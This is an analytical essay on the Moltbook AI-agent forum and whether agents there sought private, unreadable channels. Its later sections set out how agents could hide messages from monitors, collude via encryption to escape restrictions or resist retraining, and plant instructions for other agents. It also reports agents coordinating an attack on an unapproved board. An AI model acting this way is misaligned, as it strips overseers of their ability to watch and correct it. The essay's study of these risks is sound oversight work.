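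Operators' statements need the same caution, because an operator who says that his agent acted alone has a better story, and often a more appealing product, than one who admits to writing the script. The person behind an agent called samaltman claimed that he had told it only to "save the environment", and that it then flooded the site with messages and locked him out until he unplugged the computer. Alexander judged the story to be performance art in Astral Codex Ten. *Welcome to Moltbook* also guessed that the operator had engineered it, but said that events had probably gone further than he intended. Alexander also doubted a man who said that his agent had founded a religion while he slept.

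### What would settle who wrote the two real posts

The evidence that could decide the matter is, or was, in the session transcripts on the operators' own computers. For the encryption post and the question about English, an investigator would look for the session that sent the post to Moltbook and read back from it. Each way of producing a post would leave a different trace:

- If the agent wrote the post without an order, a heartbeat started the session and the text first appears in the model's output, with no earlier message from the operator on the subject.
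- If the operator chose the subject and the model the wording, his request comes before the model's text.
- If he dictated the post, the text first appears in his own message.
- If someone used the API key directly, no session matches the time of the post.

A single session would not be enough, because an instruction given days earlier could survive in the agent's memory. The investigator would also need the SOUL.md, the memory files and the operator's messages from the day he set up the agent. An operator with a reputation or a product to protect could edit these files before handing them over. Moltbook's record of when each request arrived and any logs kept by the company running the model would make that harder. Neither operator is known to have published such records. They would be especially useful in the case of @wjayesh, whose reported denial is specific enough for a transcript to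 confirm or refute.

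## The view that the agents were imitating familiar text

Many commentators would have denied that the agents wanted privacy even if the operators' transcripts had become public and shown that both agents wrote their posts without any instruction. In their view, a language model writes a request for a private channel, just as it writes a sonnet or a cover letter, because it has learned from many examples and its input prompts it to write another.

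The argument runs as follows:

1. Language models learn from enormous quantities of human writing. This includes science fiction about machines that turn on their makers, and forum threads in which users ask to continue in private.
2. A model produces text that fits its input. On Moltbook, the input tells the model that it is an AI agent on a forum for AI agents (and SKILL.md suggests "AI/agent life" as a topic), so it writes what such an agent would plausibly write.
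3. Other agents read the post. It becomes part of their input and makes similar posts more likely.
4. Requests for secrecy can therefore appear and multiply without any agent having a goal that secrecy would serve.

If the first three steps are right, the posts can be explained without assuming that the agents had a goal. Some people who make the argument conclude from this that the agents had no goal, which is a stronger claim.

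### Who makes the argument

Kahn gives the fullest version of this view in Fortune. He writes that a Moltbook agent probably has no objective of its own and asks for a private channel because this is "a statistically likely thing for a bot to say" on such a site. He traces the request to science fiction and to Reddit users who want to message someone privately. Dhruv Batra, who worked on the 2017 Facebook experiment, suggested another source. He told Kahn that "we're hearing an echo of an echo of an echo" and that he assumed the models had read the press coverage of that experiment.

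In *A Social Network for A.I. Bots Only. No Humans Allowed*, Willison repeats his comment to the New York Times that when one bot wonders whether it is conscious, others reply and "they just play out science fiction scenarios" from their training data. He called most of the site "complete slop", although his first article had praised its practical tips, such as one agent's account of how it learned to operate an Android phone. The journalist Max Read, whom Brown quotes, treated the whole site as a science fiction story that the agents were writing together. In his account, the prompt for the story was the premise of Moltbook itself, a group of AIs with their own Reddit.

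The Economist's article *A social network for AI agents is full of introspection—and threats* (2026) is more cautious, saying that the agents "may simply be mimicking" the social media in their training data. It offers this "humdrum explanation" for why the agents seem sentient, but does not apply it to secrecy. It also cites David Holtz of Columbia University, who found language about identity in 68% of posts from the first three and a half days.

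Will Douglas Heaven offers a different explanation in a passage from MIT Technology Review, which Schneier (2026) reproduces in *On Moltbook*. Heaven argues that even posts written by bots result from human control, "more puppetry than autonomy". In the same passage, Cobus Greyling of Kore.ai, a company that builds agents for businesses, goes further and says that "nothing happens without explicit human direction". This is too strong, because the heartbeat lets an agent post without a new instruction. Heaven's claim is easier to defend, since operators choose the persona and model and decide whether the agent joins.

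Heaven and Read would disagree about whether the talk of secrecy would continue without the operators. It should continue much as before if the training text and the setting produce it, but fade if the operators' instructions do.

### What happened in the 2017 experiment

What caused the Facebook bots' odd language was quite different from anything at work on Moltbook.

*Deal or No Deal?* (Lewis, Yarats and colleagues, 2017) describes chatbots that bargained over a handful of books, hats and balls. Each player was privately told how many points each item was worth to it, with all the items together worth 10. The players chatted and then separately recorded the deal, and both scored zero if their records differed. The researchers first collected 5,808 such negotiations between people and trained a model on them to predict what a person would write next. This model imitated people fluently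 but gave in too easily.

They then used reinforcement learning, a form of training that strengthens whatever behaviour earns a reward. The model negotiated with a second model, and wording that led to a higher score became more likely. The score depended on the items won, not on the quality of the English. When both models changed together, they could settle on any string of words that reliably got them a deal, even if a person could not follow it. Kahn gives the example "i i can i i i everything else", which meant that the speaker would take three items and leave the rest.

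Lewis and colleagues treated this drift as a minor technical problem with a simple fix. They report that updating both models "led to divergence from human language", so they left the second model as it was after imitation training. They also gave the first model a round of practice on the human dialogues after every four rounds of reward training.

In the 2017 Facebook experiment, the bots slipped into a shorthand without ever proposing one, which can happen when reward training is applied to a shared task. The agents on Moltbook proposed a new language in fluent English, and no known post shows them using it. That is what one would expect from a model trained on many texts about secret languages. The Facebook experiment therefore supports the imitation argument by contrast, and it is a poor precedent for the view that the Moltbook agents had discovered the advantages of secrecy for themselves.

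### Kahn's claim about reinforcement learning

Kahn also bases his argument on how the Moltbook models were trained. He writes that they learned mostly from human text and "only a tiny bit through reinforcement learning", and that they had stopped learning by the time they posted.

He gives no figure or source for the first claim, and it remains unconfirmed for the models in use in early 2026. According to The Economist, Claude 4.5 was the most popular choice for OpenClaw. It is also unclear what "a tiny bit" measures. Reward training could make up a small share of a model's training text and still have a large effect on its behavior. In the Facebook experiment, the imitation stage went through the human dialogues 30 times, while the reward stage used only 4,086 simulated conversations. Yet the model's average score against the purely imitative one rose from 5.4 to 7.1 out of 10. Against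 people, it got slightly better terms in the deals it made but reached a deal less often, 67% of the time instead of 77%. Lewis and colleagues also found their agents feigning interest in worthless items so they could later concede them. These were small models playing a narrow game, so the numbers do not carry over to Claude, but they show that Kahn's conclusion does not follow from the size of the share alone.

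The second claim is right about the models' internal settings, which stayed fixed while the agents used Moltbook. This rules out a repeat of 2017, because no reward on the site could have retrained the models towards secrecy. But the models could still have had an aim, since one acquired in training would remain in the finished model, just as a chess program that learns nothing during a game still plays to win.

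An agent's behaviour can also change while its settings stay fixed, because its memory files and the posts it reads keep changing. *The Moltbook Files* (Brach, Beltoft and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier research in which Moltbook agents drifted from their assigned roles towards the general patterns of their training data, and shifted what they wrote towards whatever attracted upvotes. The drift towards training data favours the imitation argument. The shift towards upvoted content is closer to adaptation, although the change is in the text an agent reads and not in the model.

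### Familiar text and an unfamiliar forum

Few people dispute that the models were trained on the relevant material. Reddit is a major source of training data, and Astral Codex Ten points out that the forum r/SubredditSimulator showed long ago how well bots can imitate Reddit's style.

The difficulty with this view is that the training text also contains almost everything else. Forum users have asked for privacy, and others have answered that honest people have nothing to hide. Agents wrote both kinds of post on Moltbook, where Pablo wanted communication that humans could not read and Pumpkin asked why anyone needed to hide. Imitation would explain either post equally well, so it does not explain why an agent wrote one rather than the other. The encryption post resembles a programmer's announcement of a new tool more than it does science fiction. Models are trained on thousands of such announcements,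 so imitation can explain this post too, but only because it can explain nearly any post.

The site's general tone counts against the idea that agents were mostly imitating dystopian novels. Brach and colleagues ran automatic classifiers over about 232,000 posts from the first 12 days and rated 66.6% of them neutral, 19.5% positive and 13.9% negative. Anger was the leading emotion in 63 posts and fear in 258. They suggest this may be due to the later stage of training, in which developers discourage hostile language. If so, the agents sounded more like the polite assistants they were trained to be than like the machines in novels. However, these classifiers measure tone and would probably score a calm proposal for an unreadable language as neutral.

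Moltbook's imitators are a better test of how much the setting matters. Within days they included AgentChan, modelled on the notoriously offensive forum 4chan, and MoltHub, a parody of a pornography site. Scott Alexander reported in Astral Codex Ten that the agents on AgentChan used 4chan's formatting correctly but were not especially offensive, and that the posts on MoltHub were not especially pornographic. The setting had changed the form of the posts more than their content. Safety training may have held the agents back, and it might have less effect on requests for encryption. Still, these cases make it doubtful that a forum for agents is enough by itself to make a model ask for secrecy.

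Models also return to some subjects without any forum to prompt them. Alexander recalls that Anthropic let two copies of Claude talk about whatever they liked, and they ended up discussing cosmic bliss. In another Anthropic experiment, an agent running a vending machine and the agent supervising it sometimes chatted all night about "eternal transcendence". Cohney (2026), in *What the Moltbook experiment is teaching us about AI*, compares this to repeatedly asking an image generator for a "more awesome" picture of a dog until the dog is flying through galaxies. These habits help explain why consciousness was so popular on Moltbook, but they are less useful for explaining the requests for encryption, which are practical. The closest parallel to those requests is a Platformer anecdote about Act I, a 2024 project that put several chatbots in conversation with one another and with people. The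 bots tried to stage a revolution, backed out and then tried to cover up the evidence.

### Whether the agents set one another off

An agent that replies to a post has read it, so the post can influence the reply, sometimes strongly. *Got a Secret?* (2026), a study of privacy among language-model agents, reports that after personal details came up in one of its simulated conversations, later agents went further and added family history that nobody had asked for. The study concludes that agents "need not internalise community norms to be influenced by them"; seeing the other messages is enough. In the same way, one post about secrecy could lead to several others even if none of the agents had a settled opinion about it.

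The evidence for such chains on Moltbook itself is mixed. *Agents in the Wild* (2026), a study of the site's social structure, reports that conversations went no deeper than four replies and that only 4.1% of relationships between agents were reciprocal. Brach and colleagues found threads up to 31 levels deep, but these were rare, and the great majority of comments replied directly to the original post. *Agents in the Wild* also found that the agents who talked most about consciousness and community interacted with the fewest others. This finding doesn't fit well with Willison's description of one bot raising the subject and others joining in, though an agent can read a post and imitate it later without replying.

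The individual cases also give little support to this view. Lemonade and Pumpkin objected to Pablo's post, so reading about secrecy did not make those two agents ask for it. Alexander, who read more of the site than most people, knew of only one agent, eudaemon_0, that had made another agent's idea a lasting part of its outlook. The idea was AI-Noon's concept of *ikhlas*, or sincerity.

### Alexander's trial

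Alexander tested part of the argument by asking his own agent, a copy of Claude, to participate in Moltbook. Astral Codex Ten reports that the agent's comments fell "within the same distribution" as everyone else's. Platformer cites the result as one of several signs that bots wrote much of the site.

The trial shows what a model can do with little prompting, but not how often other agents worked that way. Alexander judged the resemblance himself, knowing which comments were his agent's. He does not mention the agent posting about secrecy. The trial also cannot distinguish imitation from a real wish, because his copy of Claude would write like the others whether the copies shared some inclination or were all imitating the same books and forums.

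A researcher could run a larger trial with several hundred identical agents. Some would read a Moltbook feed that included calls for private channels, others would read the same feed without those posts, and the rest would read an ordinary programmers' forum. If the first group raised the subject far more often than the second, that would show the posts were spreading by example. A difference between the second and third groups would show the effect of being on a forum for agents.

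Alexander also asked his agent whether its comments were genuine or only imitation. It answered that they were probably a mixture. It had been commenting on a post about the gap between one session and the next, and said it had connected the question to its current job, debugging XML files for a mod Alexander was making. He remarks that asking an agent only moves the problem back a step, because someone then has to interpret the answer. Alexander did know whether the agent had been working on his files, but nobody can check whether the post "did... resonate", as the agent put it.

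### Whether imitation rules out an aim

In his second Astral Codex Ten survey, he builds a general test on this kind of difference. He sets aside the question of what an agent feels and asks whether its post has real causes and real effects. His example is an agent that complains about hating its work on a cryptocurrency site. To look for a cause, one would check whether it really has such a job, and whether agents complain more when the job is full of bugs and changing demands. To look for an effect, one would let the agent choose the next day between making money with another cryptocurrency site and with an online shop, and see whether it avoids the cryptocurrency site. If the complaint has both a real cause and a real effect, it is natural to say that the project annoys the agent, whatever is or isn't going on inside it.

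The same test applies to the encryption post. Its complaint about sharing information between machines would have a real cause if it came from a real agent that had two machines and no private link between them, and if agents in that position made more such requests than agents without the problem. To test for an effect, an investigator could give the agent a harmless file to deliver and offer it two routes, one open and one encrypted. If the agent kept choosing the encrypted route, even when it was slower and nobody had mentioned privacy, it would want encryption in every sense that matters to an engineer. The effect has to show in the agent's own later choices, so sales of the app would not count, since an advertisement can persuade its readers without its author wanting anything.

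Nobody is known to have run this test, but some facts bear on it. eudaemon_0's operator built the app, which is a real cause of a kind, although it is the operator's project and not the agent's predicament. The predicaments in the post may be fiction. *moltbook data repository*, a page on the forum LessWrong that offers a download of the site's contents, warns that models made up many of the stories there, possibly most of them. Alexander found an agent thanking another for a tip because it "used to spend weeks" debating the right architecture, though agents of its kind had existed for only a few weeks. The best candidate for a real effect is eudaemon_0's private conversation with AI-Noon. Alexander guesses that it took place through ClaudeConnect and that the app kept AI-Noon's messages permanently in eudaemon_0's input, which would explain why eudaemon_0 later mentioned *ikhlas* everywhere.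 If he is right, two agents used the encrypted channel, and it changed how one of them behaved.

Under this test, a model can be imitating and still have an aim. Alexander imagines a man at a Renaissance fair who plays a barbarian warlord so faithfully that he gathers a horde, robs the bank and overthrows the mayor, though at each moment he is only asking what a barbarian would do. Similarly, a chatbot that plays a helpful assistant and gives a correct recipe has still helped. Imitation describes how a model produces its sentences, but whether it has an aim depends on how its actions fit together over time. Kahn could therefore be right about where the request for a private channel came from and wrong that it had no objective.

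Alexander judged Moltbook as a whole "not too real yet". Agents founded religions, governments and political movements and then abandoned them, which he attributed to the models' limits. He said the best Claude model of the time, working without guidance, could manage only tasks that would take a person about four hours, and he expected that limit to double every five months. He named eudaemon_0 as a partial exception, because it did seem to be pursuing a broader goal of letting agents communicate. He guessed, while admitting he had no conclusive evidence, that this persistence came from a human's direct guidance, a standing prompt, or some unusual feature of the messaging app. A standing prompt to promote ClaudeConnect would have given the agent an aim that passes his test, because the agent would keep returning to the subject and choose whatever spread the app. It would then have been pursuing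 its operator's aim in language learned from training text.

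## The view that the posts were a warning whoever wrote them

Some observers thought the posts about private channels deserved attention whether an operator, a marketer or a model's training data was behind them. They made a strong claim or a weaker one, and sometimes switched between the two without saying so. The strong claim is that agents on Moltbook were beginning to evade human oversight. The weaker claim is that the episode showed how such evasion could start, because it brought together many capable agents, a place for them to meet, tools for hiding messages, and operators who often paid little attention.

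The strong claim depends heavily on who wrote the posts. If a developer ordered the encryption post to promote his app, no agent was evading anyone by publishing it. The weaker claim could be true even if every famous post was an advertisement or a forgery, but it needs separate evidence that agents had private channels available and would use them.

### Musk, Karpathy and the retreat to the weaker claim

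Elon Musk came closest to the strong claim. On 30 January, an X user posted screenshots of agents proposing an "agent-only language" and wrote "We're COOKED". The Daily Wire (2026) reports that the investor Bill Ackman called this frightening and asked Musk what he thought, and that Musk answered "Concerning". The screenshots Musk was reacting to probably included the post Stewart could not find on Moltbook.

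Musk made his better-known remark the next day, in reply to Andrej Karpathy. Fortune (2026) quotes it as "Just the very early stages of the singularity", a term for the hypothetical point at which machines outgrow human intelligence and control. He added that humanity was using much less than a billionth of the Sun's power, so he seems to have been thinking more about the long-term growth of civilisation than about secret messages. Neither remark includes a reason that anyone could check.

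In his first post, Karpathy called Moltbook "genuinely the most incredible sci-fi takeoff-adjacent thing" he had seen recently ("takeoff" is a rapid rise in AI ability that people may be unable to control). Part of what impressed him was that agents were discussing "even how to speak privately". After critics accused him of hype, he called the site a "dumpster fire", as Fortune reports, and advised people not to run the software on their own computers. He had run his in isolation and was still scared.

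Karpathy kept part of his original view, however. Field quotes his argument that each agent was now fairly capable, with its own data, tools and instructions, and that a network of them on this scale was "simply unprecedented". He doubted that a coordinated machine uprising was under way but expected a security mess, perhaps including text that spread from agent to agent like a virus. He thought his critics were looking at the current point when they should have been looking at the slope. This claim is weaker than his original one and no longer depends on whether any particular screenshot is real.

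George Chalhoub, a professor at University College London, told Fortune (2026) that the spectacle was "mostly performative (and some of it's faked)" but deserved attention as a warning. If toy agents on a Reddit clone could cause so much chaos, he asked, what would happen when agents ran company infrastructure or financial transactions? Ethan Mollick of the Wharton business school, whom Field quotes, also described the current activity as "mostly roleplaying by people & agents", but saw a future risk that independent agents would coordinate in strange ways and quickly get out of control.

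Zvi Mowshowitz, a blogger who wrote a long survey of the reaction on LessWrong, defended the weaker claim in more detail. He accepted that someone might have engineered or forged any given viral post, but he was confident that close variants of most of these posts had really occurred elsewhere. He welcomed Moltbook as an experiment and a wake-up call because it was happening in the open, mostly in English, at a time when agents could do little harm except to people who had recklessly exposed their own computers. However, if a post is fake, it only illustrates the similar cases elsewhere. Those cases are the evidence, and each needs checking too.

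Harlan Stewart, who had traced the screenshots, shared the worry but did not accept the evidence. He told Field that "AI scheming is a real thing that we should care about" and that it could become more common. *Scheming in the wild* by Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs (2026) defines scheming as the covert pursuit of misaligned goals by AI systems. Stewart pointed to research in which OpenAI models tried to avoid shutdown and Anthropic models seemed to behave differently when they recognised a test. He called Moltbook "not a very clean experiment" because operators could direct their agents with prompts.

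His examples come from tests, and Shaffer Shane and colleagues warn that behaviour in a test may not occur in the real world. They therefore call for evidence from real use. Moltbook was real use, but nobody controlled or recorded what people told their agents. The posts also fit the definition badly, since a proposal made in English on a public forum is not covert.

### Alexander's argument from readable communication

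In Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander offered a reason to care about the posts regardless of who wrote them. He drew on *AI 2027*, a scenario he helped write about a fictional company called OpenBrain. One of the main differences between the scenario's better and worse branches is how OpenBrain's agents talk to one another.

Agents working on the same project can exchange information in words, through something like the office chat program Slack, or as activations, the long lists of numbers that a model computes internally before it chooses its next word. Activations contain much that the model never puts into words, so agents that exchanged them directly could tell each other more in less time, but people can't read them. Alexander argues that if agents use words, people can watch them interact, get an idea of their "personalities" and stop misbehaviour while it is still minor. If the agents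 exchange activations, they can plot with little risk that anyone will notice. A company that lets its agents communicate this way can therefore lose its early warning before any agent has misbehaved.

This makes the proposals for an agent-only language more important than their origin would suggest. ClawdJayesh's stated reason for dropping English was efficiency, and a company could have the same reason to let its agents exchange activations. Even if no agent wanted secrecy, an engineer who wanted faster, cheaper agents could make their messages unreadable, and the people supervising them would lose just as much oversight.

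The argument applies less directly to encryption, because operators could still read their own agents' transcripts. But encryption would hide the messages from everyone else, including researchers who study agents and operators whose own agents are being misled. Oversight would then depend on individual operators, and those who had set up an agent for fun might not read its transcripts.

Mowshowitz pointed out that agents could hide signals in ordinary-looking posts, although other agents would have to know what to look for. Supervisors also have to read the posts, and Moltbook was producing tens of thousands a day within its first week, though software can do some of the reading. METR (2026), a research organisation that evaluates AI models for dangerous behaviour, found that the most advanced models still reasoned in natural language on hard tasks, which made monitoring their reasoning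 likely to work. Monitoring systems in use had caught many instances of harmful behaviour, but they varied in quality and could be disabled or fooled. METR studied what models write while working on a task, not what agents write to each other, but the finding supports Alexander's premise that supervisors can make use of readable text.

Alexander concluded that Moltbook should stay open. He thought some AI company would probably get scared and cut off OpenClaw's access to its models, or retrain them not to play such games, but he hoped this would not happen. If agents were going to act strangely, he wanted people to see it while the agents were still "silly lobster-Redditors that can be shut down easily" (the lobster is OpenClaw's mascot).

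He was less sure what the agents' talk of plotting meant. In his second survey for Astral Codex Ten, he suggested that pretended plotting would become real if agents became competent enough, unless their safety training held them back. If the training worked, they might stop and say that the roleplay had been fun. But a forum full of lobsters might be so unlike the conversations used in safety training that the training would fail. He could not tell from the January posts which would happen, because the agents were not yet capable of carrying out a plot.

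### The argument from a working channel

A second argument is about the software the posts advertised. ClaudeConnect was a working tool that let agents talk privately, and it would have existed even if every viral screenshot had been false. Any commercial motive behind it doesn't change this, since agents can use an encrypted channel whether or not the tool's maker wanted publicity.

According to this argument, a large group of agents might use such a channel at night, while their operators slept, to pool ideas about how to improve themselves, escape from a restricted computer or resist retraining. No agent would have to solve any of these problems alone. The group could publish partial results online in a form that models can read and people can't, such as invisible characters, and AI companies might unknowingly include them in the training text for the next generation of models. Operators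 could switch off their own agents, but many wouldn't, because they were unaware of the risk, unconcerned, or charmed by the idea of an agent with private friends. No one person or company would be responsible for the whole network.

The last step of the argument is that it is hard to be confident that no meaningful collusion is taking place, given Moltbook's claim of nearly three million agents, the existence of the tools, and some incentive to use them.

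The software existed, and shared responsibility does tend to leave gaps, but the argument depends on agents being able to decide what to tell their operators about their private conversations. eudaemon_0's message to Karpathy contradicts this. It compares ClaudeConnect to the messaging app Signal, whose encryption keeps out third parties but not the people in the conversation. eudaemon_0 was promoting ClaudeConnect, but its message is consistent with how OpenClaw stores transcripts. An agent would also have to delete or disguise its own records to hide a conversation from an attentive operator, which is much harder than installing an app.

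### Who used the private channels

The argument would be much stronger if agents had adopted these tools without being told to. No public count of ClaudeConnect's users is known. The only identified exchange that may have used the app is eudaemon_0's conversation with AI-Noon. Since eudaemon_0 belonged to the app's maker, that conversation is weak evidence of what other agents would do unprompted.

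The best figure for private conversation comes from Moltbook's direct messages, which had no end-to-end encryption. Wiz's *Hacking Moltbook* reports that the exposed database held 4,060 private conversations between agents when the firm examined it at the end of January. If each conversation had two participants, at most 8,120 agents took part, or about 0.5% of the 1.5 million that the site claimed. The true number is probably smaller, since some agents must have had several conversations. Wiz does not say how many of the conversations an operator ordered, or break them down by subject.

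Wiz reports that some of the messages contained passwords for other services, including OpenAI API keys in plain text. Anyone with such a key can run up charges on its owner's account, so an agent that gives away its operator's key does damage even if it isn't trying to escape control. Users had assumed that the messages were private, and Wiz attributes the exposure to a configuration error by Moltbook. It isn't clear how often a person told an agent to share a key and how often the agent did so by itself.

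Similar tools appeared elsewhere, and their stated purposes are practical. claw-link, which works with OpenClaw agents, is promoted for scheduling meetings and coordinating projects, with the assurance that owners can read the logs and intervene at any time. AgentChannel offers encrypted messaging for coding agents. A different encrypted tool, also called claw-link, had 1,329 downloads, according to Pkg Stats' *claw-link* page. A download count is a poor measure of use, because one person can download a package many times and never send a message. It also doesn't show whether a programmer installed the tool or an agent ran the installation command on its own initiative.

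There is good evidence that private channels for agents existed and some evidence that agents exchanged private messages. There is no comparable evidence that agents sought out an encrypted service unprompted or used one to work against their operators. Encryption would make such collusion hard to detect from outside, so the lack of reports does not rule it out, but it is not evidence for it either.

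### From millions of agents to likely collusion

The size of the population was supposed to fill this gap. The argument is that if enough agents have the opportunity to collude, some of them will probably try. If the agents are independent and each has a chance *p* of trying, the probability that at least one of *n* agents tries is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

The value of *n* is much lower than the site's figures suggest. The study *The Platform Is Mostly Not a Platform* (2026) identified 175,036 distinct agents in a sample of about 93% of the posts and 79% of the comments from Moltbook's first 61 days. That is roughly 6% of the 2.8 million agents that Moltbook claimed in March. *MoltGraph* (2026), a dataset for detecting coordinated accounts, describes a site shaped by a small number of high-output agents. It lists 49,461 comments but only 672 distinct commenters under the most discussed post, "The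 Nightly Build: Why you should ship while your human sleeps".

The value of *p* is unknown, and the answer depends heavily on it:

| Chance that a given agent tries | At least one among 2.8 million | At least one among 175,000 |
|---|---|---|
| One in a million | 94% | 16% |
| One in a billion | 0.3% | Less than 0.02% |

A large population therefore makes collusion likely only if each agent's chance of colluding is high enough. Nobody has measured that chance, and it can't be inferred from the size of the site.

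The agents were not independent either. Many ran on the same few models, had read the same SKILL.md and belonged to the same owners. If those models reliably refuse to work against their operators, a million copies will mostly refuse too, but if some common prompt overcomes the refusal, thousands of agents could fail together and the danger could be much greater than the calculation suggests. Testing one model under many prompts would therefore reveal more than counting accounts.

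Collusion also requires at least two agents to find each other and keep in touch. A large population may make this more likely, but very few of the more than 15 billion possible pairs among 175,000 agents ever had a conversation. David Holtz estimated that 93.5% of agents' remarks went unanswered, as Lichtenberg reports. His figure covers public comments, and a private channel might attract agents that were more willing to talk, but activity on the public site gives little reason to expect sustained cooperation. One brief attempt by two agents would also fall far short of the meaningful collusion that the argument concerns.

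Finally, the number of accounts does not show who controlled them. *The Platform Is Mostly Not a Platform* could not distinguish autonomous agents from ones that people directed or operated. *When Agents Talk* (2026), a study of manipulation on Moltbook, calls the typical agent more "a programmable persona than an independent actor" and notes that an operator can configure one for spam or manipulation. The study found that people had done something close to this, getting around agent verification and running large campaigns of spam and of hidden instructions aimed at other agents. This weakens the inference that agents were colluding on their own, but it supports the weaker claim in another way. A person with a fleet of agents could use a private channel to coordinate attacks on other people's agents, and those people would be harmed whether the idea came from a person or an agent.

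### Words and conduct

The January posts show that accounts proposed private channels, but even a sincere proposal does not show that its author would act on it. Actions leave other evidence, such as messages sent through an unauthorised channel or files moved without permission, and agents can act without announcing it. METR's June report found that agents faced with hard tasks routinely took deceptive or overreaching actions to complete them or to appear to have done so. An overseer who watched only for public declarations would have missed most of what METR found. Outside artificial scenarios, METR knew of no agents taking egregious actions to gain long-term power.

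A clearer case of conduct followed in July 2026. Investigators from METR and the research group Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI studying its agents' behavior during a series of tests. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), published in August, describes agents that used a shared message board nobody had approved to coordinate an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Greenblatt (2026), one of the investigators, writes in a summary with the same title that about 1,200 agents were on the board.

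The investigators worked from records of what the agents had done, so they did not have to infer behaviour from a screenshot or wonder whether a marketer had supplied the text. The agents were also supposed to be in separate, closed test environments, so communicating at all broke a restriction, whereas an agent that posted on Moltbook was doing what its operator had sent it to do.

The July incident makes the weaker claim considerably more credible, since it shows that agents can use an unauthorised channel in practice. It does not show that the January posts were sincere. OpenAI's agents were pursuing a test result in July, while most Moltbook agents ran on OpenClaw, often with a Claude model, and had no shared task. The incident also does not show who chose the words of the encryption post, or whether the missing post in the screenshot was real.

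## Whether people could post under an agent's name

According to Platformer, Matt Schlicht wanted only agents to be able to post directly to Moltbook, but the site he opened in January did not enforce this. A person could register an account and write its posts by hand. Moltbook had also left its database open, so a stranger could post under the name of someone else's agent or change existing posts. Any of these weaknesses could explain a post about private channels if it existed when the post appeared and someone used it.

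### Posting without an agent

Reece Rogers, a journalist at Wired, got onto Moltbook by personally sending the commands in the site's instructions for agents. Wired published his account on 3 February. BGR's *New Social Media Site Showed AI Plotting The Singularity* cites his test to support the suspicion that people were behind many of the supposed agents.

Moltbook gave a key to every account that registered, so Rogers did not have to break into anything. A writer for the security company Tenable also posted without a real agent, repeatedly asking whether any "Moltys" (a nickname for the site's agents) would like to be interviewed. Many of the replies were spam. Some seemed genuine, but the writer could not be sure that agents had written them.

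Before long, people could post without the technical skill to send the commands themselves. Gizmodo's *It Turns Out ‘Social Media for AI Agents’ Is a Security Nightmare* reports that someone had published a tool on GitHub, a site for sharing code, that let people post to Moltbook without an agent.

The number of people who posted under an agent's name is unknown, and some of the public confessions are unreliable. ETV Bharat's *The Curious Case Of 'AI-Only' Social Platform Moltbook* (2026) reproduces a 10 February post by an X user, Peter Girnus, that reads like satire. He claimed to be "Agent #847,291", described himself as a product manager in Atlanta with a golden retriever named Bayesian, and said he had created his account on 28 January. Moltbook had only about 33,000 agents two days later, so the number cannot be right if the site numbered accounts in order.

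People could use an agent's key to post under its name by 30 January, when Simon Willison copied the commands from SKILL.md. The operators of eudaemon_0 and ClawdJayesh could get their agents' keys, so either man could have written his agent's famous post himself.

### The exposed keys

Posting as someone else's agent required that agent's key. The security researcher Jamieson O'Reilly discovered on 31 January that the keys were exposed, according to BeyondMachines' *Researcher Reports that AI Social Network Moltbook Leaks All AI Agent Authentication*. The technology news site 404 Media reported the same day that the flaw would "let anyone take control of those agents to post whatever they want".

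Moltbook kept its records in Supabase, a commercial database service, and the code it sent to every visitor's browser included a key to this database. This is normal and safe if the database also has rules limiting which records each visitor can read. Moltbook had not set up those rules, so anyone could use the public key to read the agents' secret keys. Tech Newsday's *Moltbook backend misconfiguration allowed takeover of AI agents* (2026) reports that 404 Media confirmed the agents' keys were readable and, with O'Reilly's permission, changed his Moltbook account to demonstrate the problem.

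O'Reilly pointed out that a stranger could damage an owner's reputation by posting as the owner's agent. He gave Gizmodo the example of Andrej Karpathy, whose agent might suddenly promote a cryptocurrency scam or offer "fake AI safety takes". The database also held the codes people used to claim ownership of their agents. O'Reilly said that just over 16,000 of more than 1.5 million accounts had been claimed, and that a stranger could have claimed any of the others first. The ownership tweet would then have led readers to the wrong person.

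He also described a less direct attack, in which an intruder with an agent's key could publish instructions under the agent's name. The agent might later read them as its own earlier words and follow them. The model would then write the next post itself during an ordinary heartbeat, without any order from its operator. An investigator who checked the session transcript only for the operator's messages would wrongly conclude that the agent had acted unprompted, because the planted instructions would be in the text the agent had fetched from Moltbook.

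### Access to the whole database

Researchers at the security firm Wiz independently found the same misconfiguration and published their findings on Monday 2 February. Some reports blur the two discoveries. Gizmodo writes that Wiz "confirmed" the vulnerability, which implies that the firm was checking O'Reilly's work. Slashdot's *Moltbook, Reddit, and The Great AI-Bot Uprising That Wasn't* dates Wiz's discovery to that Monday, although the firm had contacted Moltbook the previous Saturday evening. Published accounts of O'Reilly's work focus on the agents' keys and ownership codes. Wiz also mapped the database, which held about 4.75 million exposed records, and tested whether an outsider could change them.

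Wiz found 35,000 email addresses in the database, along with the keys of 1.5 million agents, the records of about 17,000 owners and the 4,060 private conversations. Most of the addresses probably did not belong to agents' owners, since 29,631 were on a list of people who had signed up for early access to a planned product for developers. According to a Reuters report carried by LexisNexis, the flaw revealed the addresses of more than 6,000 owners. The two figures add up to about 35,000.

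The ratio of 88 agents to one owner shows that the advertised number of agents meant very little, but not that a typical owner was running 88 of them. Wiz concluded that Moltbook was "largely humans operating fleets of bots". But if O'Reilly was right that only about 16,000 accounts had completed the ownership check, there was roughly one confirmed agent per owner, and nearly 1.5 million registrations had no confirmed owner. A few people registering agents in bulk could have created most of those.

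Wiz tested whether outsiders could change the site by replacing the title and text of one live post with a notice about its security test. This worked even after Moltbook had blocked access to the agents' keys, so an intruder could put words under an agent's name without its key. Wiz noted that the flaw also cast doubt on the site's votes and "karma" scores, so a post's apparent popularity during the exposure is not reliable evidence that agents liked it.

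### The private messages

Wiz found that Moltbook stored agents' direct messages without encryption or access controls. Fortune (2026) reported that anyone on the internet could read them, even without an account.

This supports the encryption post's complaint about direct messages, whoever wrote it. End-to-end encryption would have made the messages in the database unreadable to an intruder, though the agents' names and the times of their messages might still have been visible. The post's author had an app to promote, but the app addressed a real weakness.

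The messages might also have shown whether agents talked differently when they had no public audience. Wiz mentions passwords and keys in them but says nothing about plots or plans to avoid oversight. This is only weak evidence that there were none, because the researchers were looking for leaked data and do not say how many conversations they read. They have since deleted everything they accessed.

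### When the posts appeared and when the database was open

Wiz published a log of the repairs, with times in UTC. Moltbook blocked access to the agents' keys at 23:29 on 31 January, to the private messages at 00:13 on 1 February, and to post editing at 00:44. At 01:00 it secured the last tables known to be exposed.

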